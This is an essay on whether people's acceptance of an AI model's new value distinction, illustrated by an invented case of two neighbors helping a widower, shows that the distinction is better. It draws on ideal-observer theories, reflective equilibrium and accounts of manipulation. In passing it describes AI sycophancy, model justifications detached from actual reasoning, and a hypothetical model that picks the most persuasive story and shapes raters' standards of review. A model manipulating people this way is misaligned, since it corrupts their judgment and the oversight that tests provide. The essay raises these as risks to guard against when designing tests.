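# When people come to accept an AI's distinction between values, and whether their agreement shows that it is better

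## How a model and people come to draw a line in different places

People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a message to a colleague was unkind or whether leaving out a fact amounts to a lie. Companies use these models to screen comments and grade the answers of other models. Each of these judgments depends on the model's concept of kindness, honesty or harm. A common way to check that concept is to compare the model's judgments with those of human raters and count each difference as a mistake by the model.

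That way of counting may sometimes be wrong. A model can separate cases that people have always lumped together, and people may agree that the difference matters once someone points it out. A *value distinction* is a line between cases that matters for how people judge them, such as the line between lying and misleading. When a model draws such a line and people do not, the model's concept may be a *refinement*, which better captures what people cared about in using the old concept, or a *conceptual error*, a changed concept that misses or distorts it. The two can look alike from outside because both appear as a gap between the model's ratings and people's.

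Earlier work on the problem took the human concept as the target. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argued in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so an AI has to match those concepts before it can match the values. Some now hope AIs will do more than match human concepts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write of cases where the model "sees further and more truly than we do". Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants AIs to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

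### Reading a concept from ratings

Researchers can find out what concept a model uses by giving it many cases and looking at where its answers change. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models arrange the same 140 moral statements in nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. The models ranked all the statements, and a fixed rule then divided the ranking into the columns. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so the arrangements show which values a person or model puts ahead of others when not all of them can rank high. The models' arrangements weakly resembled the human one, with a best score of 0.37 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

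Their results also give reason for caution about speaking of "the model's concept" at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost the same arrangement on every run, but its map barely resembled the human one, so a model's consistency doesn't show that it agrees with people. GPT-5.1 came closest to the human map on that measure, but when the researchers paraphrased its instructions, the average orderings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30. People could hardly make a sensible decision to accept or reject a distinction that changes with the wording of the question. Anyone planning to explain a model's distinction to people should first check that the model draws it reliably.

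People's and models' ratings can also agree when their concepts differ. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' judgments of a physician with people's. The physician either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Reporting the fraud raised people's rating of the physician's character by 1.23 points on a six-point scale, and it raised every model's rating too. But people saw no more wish to help others in the physician who reported than in the one who kept silent, while the models' ratings of that wish rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility towards colleagues in the physician who reported, and the models mostly did not.

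People may detect spite that the models miss, or they may be unfair to someone who took a risk to stop a fraud. The ratings show where people and the models disagree, but neither the ratings nor the correlations between them show whose picture of the whistleblower is better.

In some mismatches, it is much easier to tell whether the model or people drew the better line. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in each of 30 short moral scenarios to alter its meaning. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and cutting it off "to shave him" at 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.9 and −3.82. Both people and the model rated closing an elevator door on an elderly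 neighbor as unethical, but the model rated closing it on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.53 on the altered ones.

The reason behind the human ratings, more than the size of the gap, makes this a conceptual error. People objected to the humiliation and stopped objecting when it was removed, while the model's rating followed the wording, which nobody cared about. All four models are old by now, so the experiment is best taken as an example of this kind of error. The human ratings also had a flaw. People gave an average of +1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, presumably because many of them missed the altered word.

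### Two kinds of help

Most of the interesting cases fall between the whistleblower and the mosquito. The discussion that follows uses one invented example with invented numbers.

In one pair of stories, a widower cannot manage the online banking that his wife used to do. In the first version, a neighbor pays his bills every month. In the second, she spends a few afternoons teaching him, until he can pay them himself. Human raters, scoring kindness from 1 to 7, give the neighbor about 5.9 in both versions. They also score both kinds of help about equally across dozens of similar pairs, treating all effective help as equally kind. A model also gives the neighbor 5.9 when she teaches him, but only 4.2 when she pays the bills. It repeatedly rates help that leaves a person dependent below help that leaves them able to manage alone.

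There is a good case for calling this a refinement. People who praise help as kind plausibly care about the recipient's good, and that good includes being able to run one's own affairs. The raters may have looked only at whether the problem went away.

There is also a good case for calling it an error. Kindness might be a matter of the helper's concern and the relief it brings, in which case the model has wrongly counted a different value, self-reliance, as part of kindness. If the widower has dementia and cannot learn, and the model still marks the neighbor down for coming every month, its score ignores something nearly everyone cares about. The widower might also be able to learn but prefer the company. Another possibility, of the kind that Schröder and colleagues exposed, is that the model reacts to a phrase such as "every month" and draws no line about dependence at all. Rewording the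 stories would test for that, but it would not decide between the other two readings.

### Why more ratings do not settle it

For many tasks, asking more people, or at least better-informed people, can settle a disagreement between a model and its raters. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four collections of texts in which annotators had marked whether a statement agreed with a source passage. Where a group of models disagreed with the existing label, two experts went back to the passage and decided, without seeing either answer. Between 6 and 21 percent of the labels in these collections turned out to be wrong. When the models were more than 95 percent confident in their disagreement, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. So a model can be right when its raters are wrong, and people can find this out. But these experts had a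 passage to check, and no such passage exists for deciding what counts as kind.

In the case of the two neighbors, adding raters would make the human average more precise, but nobody disputes that average. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* raters has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. With *s* = 1, the standard error is about 0.14 points for fifty raters and about 0.014 for five thousand. The model's score of 4.2 is 1.7 points from the human average in both cases. More raters would give a more exact description of the raters' present concept, but would not settle whether that concept is right.

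Disagreement among raters is also a problem. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which better procedures can remove, from disagreement that arises because raters have to draw on their own beliefs. Careful labeling cannot remove the second kind, and a majority vote hides it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments with three annotators per comment, describes the majority label on contested comments as one that "records which side had two votes rather than a fact". Nineteen of the comments examined made derogatory generalizations about women but had the majority label "not sexist". For 14 of them, one annotator had disagreed with that label, and a model that gave the same answer as that annotator was marked wrong.

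One of the models in that study also flagged many comments that all three annotators had judged not sexist, including religious prescriptions on modesty. The prompt included the annotators' own definition of sexism, so these flags were mistakes by that definition. A fourth annotator using the same definition could not settle whether the definition itself draws the line in the right place.

We can't count on the gap closing as models improve. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match people closely on real-life dilemmas where people largely agree. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that larger and more capable models departed further from the human average. The departures also clustered by company, which fits the explanation that they come from each developer's training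 practices, though they could also reflect more refined moral judgment. The study used only one human sample and does not settle the question.

### The endorsement test

If ratings taken before any discussion cannot show which concept is better, perhaps a change in the ratings after discussion can. In the *endorsement test*, experimenters explain a model's distinction to people and treat their acceptance of it as a sign that it is a refinement. Here, they would tell the raters why help that leaves someone dependent might be less kind, let them think about it, and see whether they start to use that distinction in their judgments.

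This test is appealing because people can revise their first answers but still make the final judgment. If they reject a distinction after hearing the case for it, the test does not support that distinction. Someone who has never separated lying from misleading can learn to, and may feel afterwards that the difference had always been part of what they minded about being deceived. A comparison with fixed ratings doesn't allow for this kind of learning.

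A skilled explainer may win agreement for anything. One could easily argue the opposite about the two neighbors, that the one who comes every month is kinder because this means taking on a lasting tie to a lonely man, while the one who teaches the widower is done after a few afternoons. If the raters would have accepted that argument just as readily, their acceptance of the first one is weak evidence that it is better. Models are good at making such arguments. Schröder and colleagues recount an experiment published in 2025 in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more correct and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's, though GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model in the same family, could not tell shaving from shaming.

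To judge a result, we therefore need to consider what has changed in the person who agrees. Suppose a rater, Ines, scored the neighbors equally before the explanation and now says that the teaching neighbor was kinder. *Endorsement* means accepting a distinction as one to judge by, so Ines endorses the model's distinction only if she is prepared to use it on the next case too. She could find the explanation clever without endorsing the distinction. *Persuasion* means any communication intended to change a person's mind, whether by good reasons or by other means. Even an explanation in which every sentence is true and relevant counts as persuasion if its purpose is to change Ines's mind.

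Ines might have agreed because she had heard that the model outscores ethicists. That is *deference*, accepting a view because of who or what recommends it, without relying on the reasons given. Or the model might have told her that unusually perceptive raters tend to notice the difference. That would be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what pleases or flatters the person it is talking to. Sycophancy could also lead the model to drop its distinction as soon as she showed disapproval.

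Suppose the flattery worked, and an experimenter then asks Ines for her reasons. She may well offer a good one, about the dignity of managing one's own money. This is *rationalization*, which means finding reasons for a view one holds because of something else. Her reason may be sound, but it isn't why she came to hold the view. Models can do something similar. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave high-minded justifications, about dignity and universal rights, for choices that reflected a much cruder level of moral reasoning. A model's explanation of the line about dependence could be just as disconnected from whatever produces its ratings, and Ines would then be endorsing a distinction that the model does not draw.

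The test is meant to detect *reflective endorsement*, which is agreement that a person reaches by weighing the reasons for and against a distinction and that survives further weighing. The idea owes much to the philosopher John Rawls, whose method of reflective equilibrium is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with considered judgments about cases, made when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would account for these judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. Ines might begin with the judgment that the two neighbors are equally kind, encounter the principle that kind help leaves people able to manage alone, and lower her score for the bill-payer. Then she thinks of the man with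 dementia, finds that she cannot call his helper less kind, and narrows the principle to people who are able and willing to learn. She goes back and forth until her judgments and principles fit. Any judgment can be revised; Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". In the wide form of the method, which Rawls favored, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, so hearing only the model's side is not enough. Critics object that a person can reach a coherent set of views that is still unreasonable, and that the order and framing of cases sway even professional philosophers. Rawls allowed that the course of a person's reflection might affect where it ends, and in an endorsement test the explainer helps to set that course.

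## What people's agreement is supposed to show

Suppose a company runs the endorsement test on the two neighbors, and 70 of its 100 raters come to agree that paying the widower's bills every month was less kind than teaching him to pay them himself. To judge whether 70 is a good result, we need to know what the raters' agreement would show even if the test had gone perfectly.

An election and a criminal trial both end with a vote. Voters make someone mayor by electing her. They may choose badly, but if the officials followed the rules, the voters cannot be mistaken about who the mayor is. A jury's verdict does not determine whether the defendant robbed the shop, so a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

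On the *constitutive view*, a distinction is better because people would endorse it under good conditions, so their endorsement settles the matter, as votes settle an election. On the *evidential view*, their endorsement is fallible evidence of something that doesn't depend on it, as a jury's verdict is fallible evidence of guilt. Philosophers have mostly debated which view is correct about what is right or what is good for a person, but much of the argument also applies to concepts such as kindness.

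### Endorsement as what makes a distinction better

The constitutive view is implausible if it counts whatever people currently happen to want or think. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be doomed and would not benefit her. It also describes a person who would love pineapple and benefit from eating it, but has no desire to try it. Philosophers who base value on people's attitudes therefore usually mean the attitudes people would have under better conditions, though they disagree about what those conditions are.

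Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter and is consistent. In 1979, Richard Brandt started instead from the actual person, and called a desire rational if it would survive her repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. For example, an expert skier might want the steep slope for herself but advise her beginner self to take the gentle one.

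According to David Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a similar proposal. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated this as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, considered all the arguments at its speed and knew themselves perfectly. The AI would act on these wishes only as far as most people's wishes agreed. For instance, nearly everyone might object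 to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while disagreeing about the best pizza topping. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure for machines to follow, though, not a definition of what is good. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* described this contrast by calling the ideal-advisor theories "metaphysical" and extrapolated volition epistemic. So someone could favor the procedure and still hold the evidential view.

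These theories would lead to different tests. Someone following Brandt would bring the raters back several times and go over the facts with them each time. Someone following Lewis would ask them to imagine a year in which another person handles all their money, and would welcome raters who look after an elderly parent, since they know such arrangements well. Someone following Firth might exclude those same people because they have a stake in the answer.

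### Whether a fully informed standpoint exists

David Velleman, criticizing Brandt in 1988, doubted that "full information" picks out a single state of mind. A person can take in a fact as a bare statement, a picture or a story, and the form affects how strongly the fact moves her. Ines, the rater from the earlier example, might read that the widower "relies on" his neighbor or that he "has someone who comes every month". Both describe the same arrangement, but they may leave her with different feelings about it. If no form is the complete one, there may be no single answer to what a fully informed Ines would endorse.

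Connie Rosati made two further arguments in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One is that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants. Suppose someone who lacks empathy freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must be able to empathize with her friends to grasp how this hurts them, but she may still be unmoved by what that self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

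Rosati also argues that such an adviser could not exist. A person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is deciding whether to develop or stifle some of her own sensibilities, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves her tastes as they were. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

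Norlin replies that Rosati points to real puzzles but does not show that the adviser is impossible. He adds that both arguments work only against theories in which the adviser knows *everything* about the options. Rosati could perhaps accept a theory that requires everything the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts a person's ideals among her motivations. On that reading, someone who lacks empathy but wishes she had more has a reason to listen to an adviser who has it.

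Norlin's reply suits the endorsement test well, because any test can give raters only limited information. But it also gives more power to whoever sets the limit. Ines could learn a lot about widowers, loneliness and the psychology of dependence, and somebody has to decide how much of it she hears and in what words.

### Comparing what nobody can hold in mind together

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the fully informed person could not make the comparisons these theories require. Some things can be learned only by experience, so to judge between two lives she would have to live both. If she lives them one after the other, she brings the memory of the first into the second. In one of Sobel's examples, a person who has already had many first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. If instead she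 forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each one without knowing anything of the alternatives, and it is unclear what could combine her verdicts with any authority. Sobel concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable.

The writer Gwern, who laid out the steps of this argument in *Against utilitarianism*, considers its weak point to be the premise that the ideal judge must never err. Without that premise, a judge with incomplete memories or a rough method of comparison may be good enough. Gwern also collects later replies. Stephen Campbell proposes that the judge compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do in ordinary life. Anton Tupa denies that the judge must take up the standpoint of each life to assess it. A reader commenting on the outline adds that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of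 lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head.

The objection is weaker against the endorsement test than against theories of a whole life's value, because Ines only has to compare two ways of helping a man with his bills, and she can keep both stories in mind. Part of the difficulty remains, since a rater who has depended on a neighbor for years may have come to treasure the visits in a way no story can convey to a rater who has always managed alone. If the two still disagree after each has learned all she can from the other, a defender of the constitutive view can say that neither kind of help is kinder. That answer is consistent, but a tester should be ready for it, because a test whose only possible results are "refinement" and "error" cannot record it.

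### Why insist on good conditions

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenges the reason for improving the conditions. Sobel summarizes the objection with Enoch's example of a watch. People who want to know the time make sure their watch's battery is charged, because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and people would not have this reason to keep the battery charged.

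The same question arises for Ines. If her endorsement makes the distinction better, why does it matter that she is calm and well informed when she gives it? One could say that calm and informed people are more often right, but that assumes there is something for them to be right about, as the evidential view holds. If the answer is instead that good conditions produce more sensible answers, Enoch replies that this is ad hoc, because the theorist is adjusting the conditions until they produce the answers he already wanted.

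Sobel replies with the example of finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. A careful experimenter lets her cleanse her palate between flavors, varies the order and makes sure that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect the first one. The experimenter doesn't need to know her favorite in advance, and could even run the test double-blind. These precautions do track facts about what each flavor is like to eat, but her liking still determines which one is her favorite. In the same way, Sobel argues, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option as it is. Enoch answered in another paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which returns to the point that these theorists privilege some of people's actual responses and rarely count them all.

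Sobel's reply seems right about some of the conditions in an endorsement test. If Ines lowers the bill-payer's score because she wrongly thinks that the neighbor is taking a fee, she is judging a different story, and the tester can correct her without assuming anything about kindness. But testers usually also want raters to be impartial, to sleep on the question and to hear the other side. These conditions may not correct any false belief about the two neighbors, so a defender of the constitutive view needs some other reason for them. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Such a theorist could include those conditions in the revised idea, but would then have to admit that "better" no longer means quite what most people take it to mean.

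### Reflection that ends in different places

Joe Carlsmith has described something like the constitutive view as a best guess about ethics, but he has also raised what may be the most troubling objection to it for anyone running a test. People have a tangle of feelings, habits and principles rather than a finished list of values, and the values they reach by reflecting may depend on which books they read and which people they meet, and in what order.

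Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Does a well-conducted process of reflection include reading it? An altruist who hears of its effect may regard it as brainwashing, but once she has read it, she will say that it opened her eyes. Her opinion after reading cannot answer the question, because the novel itself produces that opinion.

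An explanation of a value distinction can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose one rater, Ines, first hears that the widower would be helpless if his neighbor moved away, and later that the monthly visits are his main company. Another rater, Tomas, hears these points in the opposite order. Each interprets the second point in light of the first, so Ines ends up thinking that the teaching neighbor was kinder, and Tomas that the visiting one was. Both know the same facts, and neither has made an identifiable mistake.

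Asking the raters which way of reflecting they trust may not help, because they may be torn about that too, or may favor a method that locks in their first impressions. Asking them after the discussion is no better. As Carlsmith notes, almost any process can pass that check, because people tend to approve of whatever converted them. So if raters say afterwards that the explanation was fair and enlightening, that is little evidence that it was.

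Carlsmith considers two responses to the problem. Different routes may converge if people reflect for long enough. Or there may be a rough answer even if there is no exact one, since hardly any plausible course of reflection would lead a person to devote her life to eating bricks. On either response, someone who holds the constitutive view can still accept a distinction that people reach by every reasonable route and reject one that they reach by none, but has no basis for judging a distinction that persuades Ines and not Tomas.

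In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith applies a similar thought to AI, using the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend people's moral practices to this case, but people may still care that an AI extends them in *their* way. They may not know what their way is, and it may differ between people. Someone who takes this position has to say whose endorsement counts before running a test.

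### Endorsement as evidence

On the evidential view, the disagreement between Ines and Tomas is easier to explain. At least one of them is wrong, as when two watches show different times. Enoch's question is also easy to answer, because good conditions make people's judgments more reliable.

Some philosophers hold that the independent thing is value itself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, attributes to James Griffin the claim that it is only reasonable to desire what is already valuable or good. Shemmer disputes this, but the evidential view doesn't depend on Griffin's claim. Whether a new concept of kindness is a refinement depends on what people cared about when they praised help as kind, which was a fact about them before anyone explained the distinction. Their later endorsement is evidence of that fact, but it may be misleading.

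The main difficulty with the evidential view is checking whether people's agreement is a reliable sign that a distinction is better. A watch can be checked against a clock, but the obvious way to find out what people cared about in kindness is to ask them, and their answers after an explanation are what is in doubt. A tester can partly avoid this problem by using distinctions whose merit is not in question. For example, people know without a theory of value that closing an elevator door on a neighbor is worse than closing it on a mosquito.

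Carlsmith's worry also arises in another form, because what people cared about when they called help kind may never have been definite enough to decide between the two neighbors. If so, there is no fact for their endorsement to be evidence of, and the evidential view can't settle the question any more than the constitutive view can.

### Judging the step instead of the destination

Both views are meant to settle whether a distinction is the right one. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, argues that people can often settle the more modest question of whether moving from one view to another was an improvement.

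In a moral dispute, Taylor recommends starting from what the other person already accepts, or could not reject with a clear head, and showing her what follows. He calls this arguing *ad hominem*, by which he means addressing the particular person, not insulting her. He rejects the assumption that reason can resolve a moral dispute only by proving a position from the ground up, using criteria that both sides have to accept. Such criteria are rarely available on deep moral questions, so people who make this assumption conclude that reason is powerless.

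He describes three forms that such arguments take. In one, the new view explains the old view's difficulties. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Once Galileo and others treated continued motion as something that needs no explanation, it became clear why the search for a hidden mover had failed. In another form, the new view succeeds in a way that the old one can neither explain nor dismiss, as modern science did by giving people new control over nature. In both forms, one can convincingly describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding, but can't describe the move back as convincingly.

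In the remaining form, which Taylor thinks is the most common in everyday life, people look directly at how the change came about. For example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. When he sees that people can love and resent the same person, he becomes sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Removing a contradiction or noticing something relevant that one had ignored works in the same way. In these cases people judge the new view to be better because the change was a gain, rather than judging the change by the new view as they normally would.

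Whenever a rater changes her mind, a tester can combine these ideas by asking whether moving from the old judgment to the new one removed an error or a confusion, and whether moving back would also remove one.

Suppose Ines scores the two neighbors equally and says that both solved the problem. The explainer asks what would happen if the neighbor moved away in the spring. The bills would pile up again in one story but not in the other. Ines says that she had not thought beyond the current month, and that a caring neighbor would have. She lowers the bill-payer's score. The change corrects an oversight that she recognizes by her own standards.

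Omar's case illustrates the reverse step. He already gives the bill-payer a lower score for the same reason, and the explainer points out that both neighbors got the bills paid. Omar knew that, so the reminder doesn't correct a mistake. If he now raises the score, he is only overlooking something he had noticed before. So far, the comparison supports the model's distinction.

But there is another way to argue for the reverse step. The explainer could ask Omar whether he has been grading how *useful* the help was instead of how *kind* the neighbor was. Omar might agree that he had mixed up the two and go back to equal scores. This would also clear up a confusion, and it relies on the same objection that first made the model's line look like an error, that self-reliance is a separate value from kindness. If both steps remove a genuine confusion, Taylor's method does not favor either concept.

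Further cases can help show which confusion was real. The explainer could describe a neighbor who pays the bills because she wrongly believes, after making a real effort to find out, that the widower cannot learn. If Ines gives this neighbor full marks although he remains dependent, then she marked the earlier neighbor down for not thinking about what he needed, rather than for leaving him dependent. She has distinguished attentive from inattentive help, which neither the model nor the raters had done. Taylor's account allows for this, because an argument of his kind shows only that one view is better than another, "whatever is ultimately true", and a third view may later replace both.

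This comparative approach is more practical because the tester has to identify a particular error but does not need an ideal standpoint. The moral graph, a more recent method for collecting people's judgments about which values are wiser, uses similar comparisons between an old value and a new one.

The approach also has a weakness. A person can accept a false account of his own confusion, which matters a great deal when the explainer is skilled. Taylor describes a friend or social worker who suggests to someone that his feelings are confused, and says that the person's acceptance of this interpretation brings about the improvement. But an explainer might tell Ines that she had been "thinking only of the outcome" when she had thought about the widower's future and decided that the monthly company outweighed it. If she agrees, she will feel that she has overcome an error she never made. Taylor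 acknowledges that the confidence in such cases is often intuitive and inarticulate, and that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, especially between people from very different cultures.

A tester can guard against this by having Ines write down her reasons before she hears any explanation. If the explainer then claims to correct an oversight, the tester can check Ines's written reasons to see whether she had overlooked anything. As a second check, an equally able explainer can try the reverse step on people like Omar.

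### What each view demands of a test

If endorsement under good conditions makes a distinction better, then whether a result counts depends entirely on the conditions of deliberation. The tester has to state in advance what the raters will know, how long they will have, who will argue against the distinction and when the discussion will end, and justify each choice without referring to the answer it is likely to produce. Sobel's ice cream taster is a good model, since the experimenter can design the whole procedure without knowing which flavor will win. A serious departure from the conditions invalidates the result rather than making it slightly less reliable, just as an election for mayor is invalid if officials leave half the voters off the roll.

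Route-dependence needs a separate test. The tester could randomly assign half the raters to hear the case for teaching and then the case for visiting, and the other half to hear them in the reverse order. Suppose 72 percent of one half and 41 percent of the other end up accepting the model's distinction. The average would be of little use, because the outcome depends heavily on the order of the arguments. Close agreement between the halves would be more reassuring, although something common to both, such as the same persuasive explainer, might still have misled them.

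In practice, no test reaches the conditions that Firth or Railton had in mind. Even someone who holds the constitutive view must therefore treat what raters accept in an actual test as a fallible prediction of what they would endorse under ideal conditions. To that extent, both views lead to the same practical requirement.

On the evidential view, the tester must above all measure how often people endorse a distinction when it is better and how often they endorse one when it is worse. Suppose an equally skillful explanation persuades 65 of 100 raters to accept a distinction that the tester chose for being worse. Then the 70 who accepted the distinction about dependence are hardly evidence that it is better. If the explanation persuades only 15, the 70 are much stronger evidence. How far the tester should change her mind depends on the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, which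 she cannot calculate from the 70 alone.

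## When a change of mind has been caused in the wrong way

Some of the 70 raters who accepted the model's distinction may have done so for reasons that have nothing to do with kindness. Ines, for instance, may have agreed because the model flattered her about how perceptive she is. If so, her agreement shouldn't count in the same way as that of a rater who agreed after realizing that the bills would pile up again in the spring. Both raters would probably say they are happy with how they reached their view, so asking them wouldn't tell the two cases apart.

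This is partly because people often fail to notice what has influenced them. But even a rater who noticed every influence on her could judge the explanation by a standard she got from it, like the altruist whom the novel turned into an egoist. So Ines's present approval can't show whether she came by it in a good way, and a tester also has to know something about how it came about.

### Approving of one's own desires

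Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement that ignores how a person's attitudes came about. In 1971 he noted that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he is moved by a desire he rejects. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it, and would try to renew it if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

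The account distinguishes between two raters who give the same score, because only one endorses her own judgment. After a moving story about a dependent old man, Ines gives the bill-paying neighbor a 4 and is glad that she now responds to dependence. Tomas also gives a 4, but he is annoyed with himself for what he thinks was just an emotional reaction to the story.

Gary Watson soon asked why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire. If Ines must endorse that one too, she needs a third desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is satisfied, meaning that she has no wish to change her dispositions. But a skilled manipulator would aim to produce this satisfaction.

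Alfred Mele described such a case in 1995. Ann, a philosopher, works extremely hard and has come to approve of this way of life after considering it over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests and prefers an easier life. Their dean wants Beth to publish more. He has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values in the same order of importance. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy. When she reflects on her devotion, she finds nothing to object to, because she judges it by values that the brainwashers also gave her.

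A test based only on their present attitudes must give Ann and Beth the same result. Mele concluded that such a test misses something, because Ann's values are her own in a way that Beth's are not. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot get rid of. Frankfurt disagreed. Everyone's character comes from causes they did not choose, and he thought that if the changed Beth wholeheartedly identifies with her new values, it makes no difference that a manipulator produced them.

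Frankfurt may be right about whether Beth is responsible for what she does next, but her approval is no evidence about whether philosophy is worth the long hours. The dean could as easily have ordered a devotion to fishing, and Beth would have approved of that just as warmly. Ann's approval is at least weak evidence, because she had years in which she might have tired of the work. For an endorsement test, what matters about a change of mind is whether the same process would have produced agreement even if the distinction had been worse.

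### Looking back at the process

In 1991, John Christman added a condition about a desire's history. He proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. He also required that nothing inhibited her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. This gives the right answer about Beth, because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had understood what they were doing. It also rules out Ines's agreement if she would have objected to the flattery.

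Christman's condition gives the wrong result for people who resist good influences. Petra, another rater, hates being corrected. The explainer asks her an innocent-sounding question about the spring, and she realizes she had forgotten what happens when the neighbor moves away. If she had recognized the question as a correction, she would have resisted changing her mind. The condition therefore counts against her change of mind, even though the change corrected a real oversight.

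Other people resist too little. A man whose parents taught him that questioning is rude may feel no urge to object when someone presses a view on him. Christman's clause about inhibited reflection covers such people, but applying it requires deciding which upbringings inhibit reflection and which teach good judgment. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to have it. If Beth learned about the dean, whether she felt alienated would depend on how much of her old dislike of being controlled the brainwashers had left in place.

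Bernard Williams asked in 2002 whether a person would keep a belief once she understood where it came from. He called this the *critical theory test*, after the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists. He was mainly concerned with disadvantaged people who believe the system they live under is just. If they believe this only because those in power taught it to them, and would stop believing it if they properly understood that, their acceptance does nothing to justify the system. A company that has its model explain the model's own distinction to raters is in a similar position to those in power, though on a far smaller scale, because it has an interest in the answer and controls what the raters hear.

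Williams's test handles Petra's case better than Christman's condition does. She may be annoyed when she learns about the innocent-sounding question, but she still has the fact she had forgotten, so she has no reason to change her mind back. The test also works for the flattery. An experimenter can tell Ines that every rater received the same remark about being perceptive. If she then returns to equal scores, her agreement should not count. If she says the remark was silly but the bills would still pile up, she at least has a reason that does not depend on the flattery.

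But people sometimes drop good beliefs when they learn where those beliefs came from. A rater who distrusts AI companies might reject a sound distinction on hearing that a chatbot wrote the argument for it, even though she can check every step herself. One could require that she respond reasonably to what she learns, but then someone else has to decide which responses are reasonable.

Christman and Williams both rely on a person's review of the process that changed her mind, so a manipulator can defeat their tests by shaping that review. For example, the model tells Ines a harrowing story about dependence and adds that people who insist on arguments about kindness have usually never cared for anyone. A week later, the experimenter tells her, fully and accurately, that the story changed her mind and that the model chose it from forty stories because it changes the most minds. This reassures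 Ines, because she now believes that people come to see what is kind by being moved. She knows all the facts, feels no alienation and keeps her belief, but the model supplied both the belief and the standard by which she reviewed it.

To avoid this, a tester can arrange a review that uses standards the model has not influenced. Ines could say before the explanation which methods she would object to, or people who did not hear the explanation could judge a record of it. But Ines's earlier standards may themselves have needed improving, and outsiders may lack an insight that the explanation gave her.

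### What counts as manipulation

A tester who cannot rely on a later review may prefer to forbid bad methods from the start. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, but philosophers disagree about which methods count.

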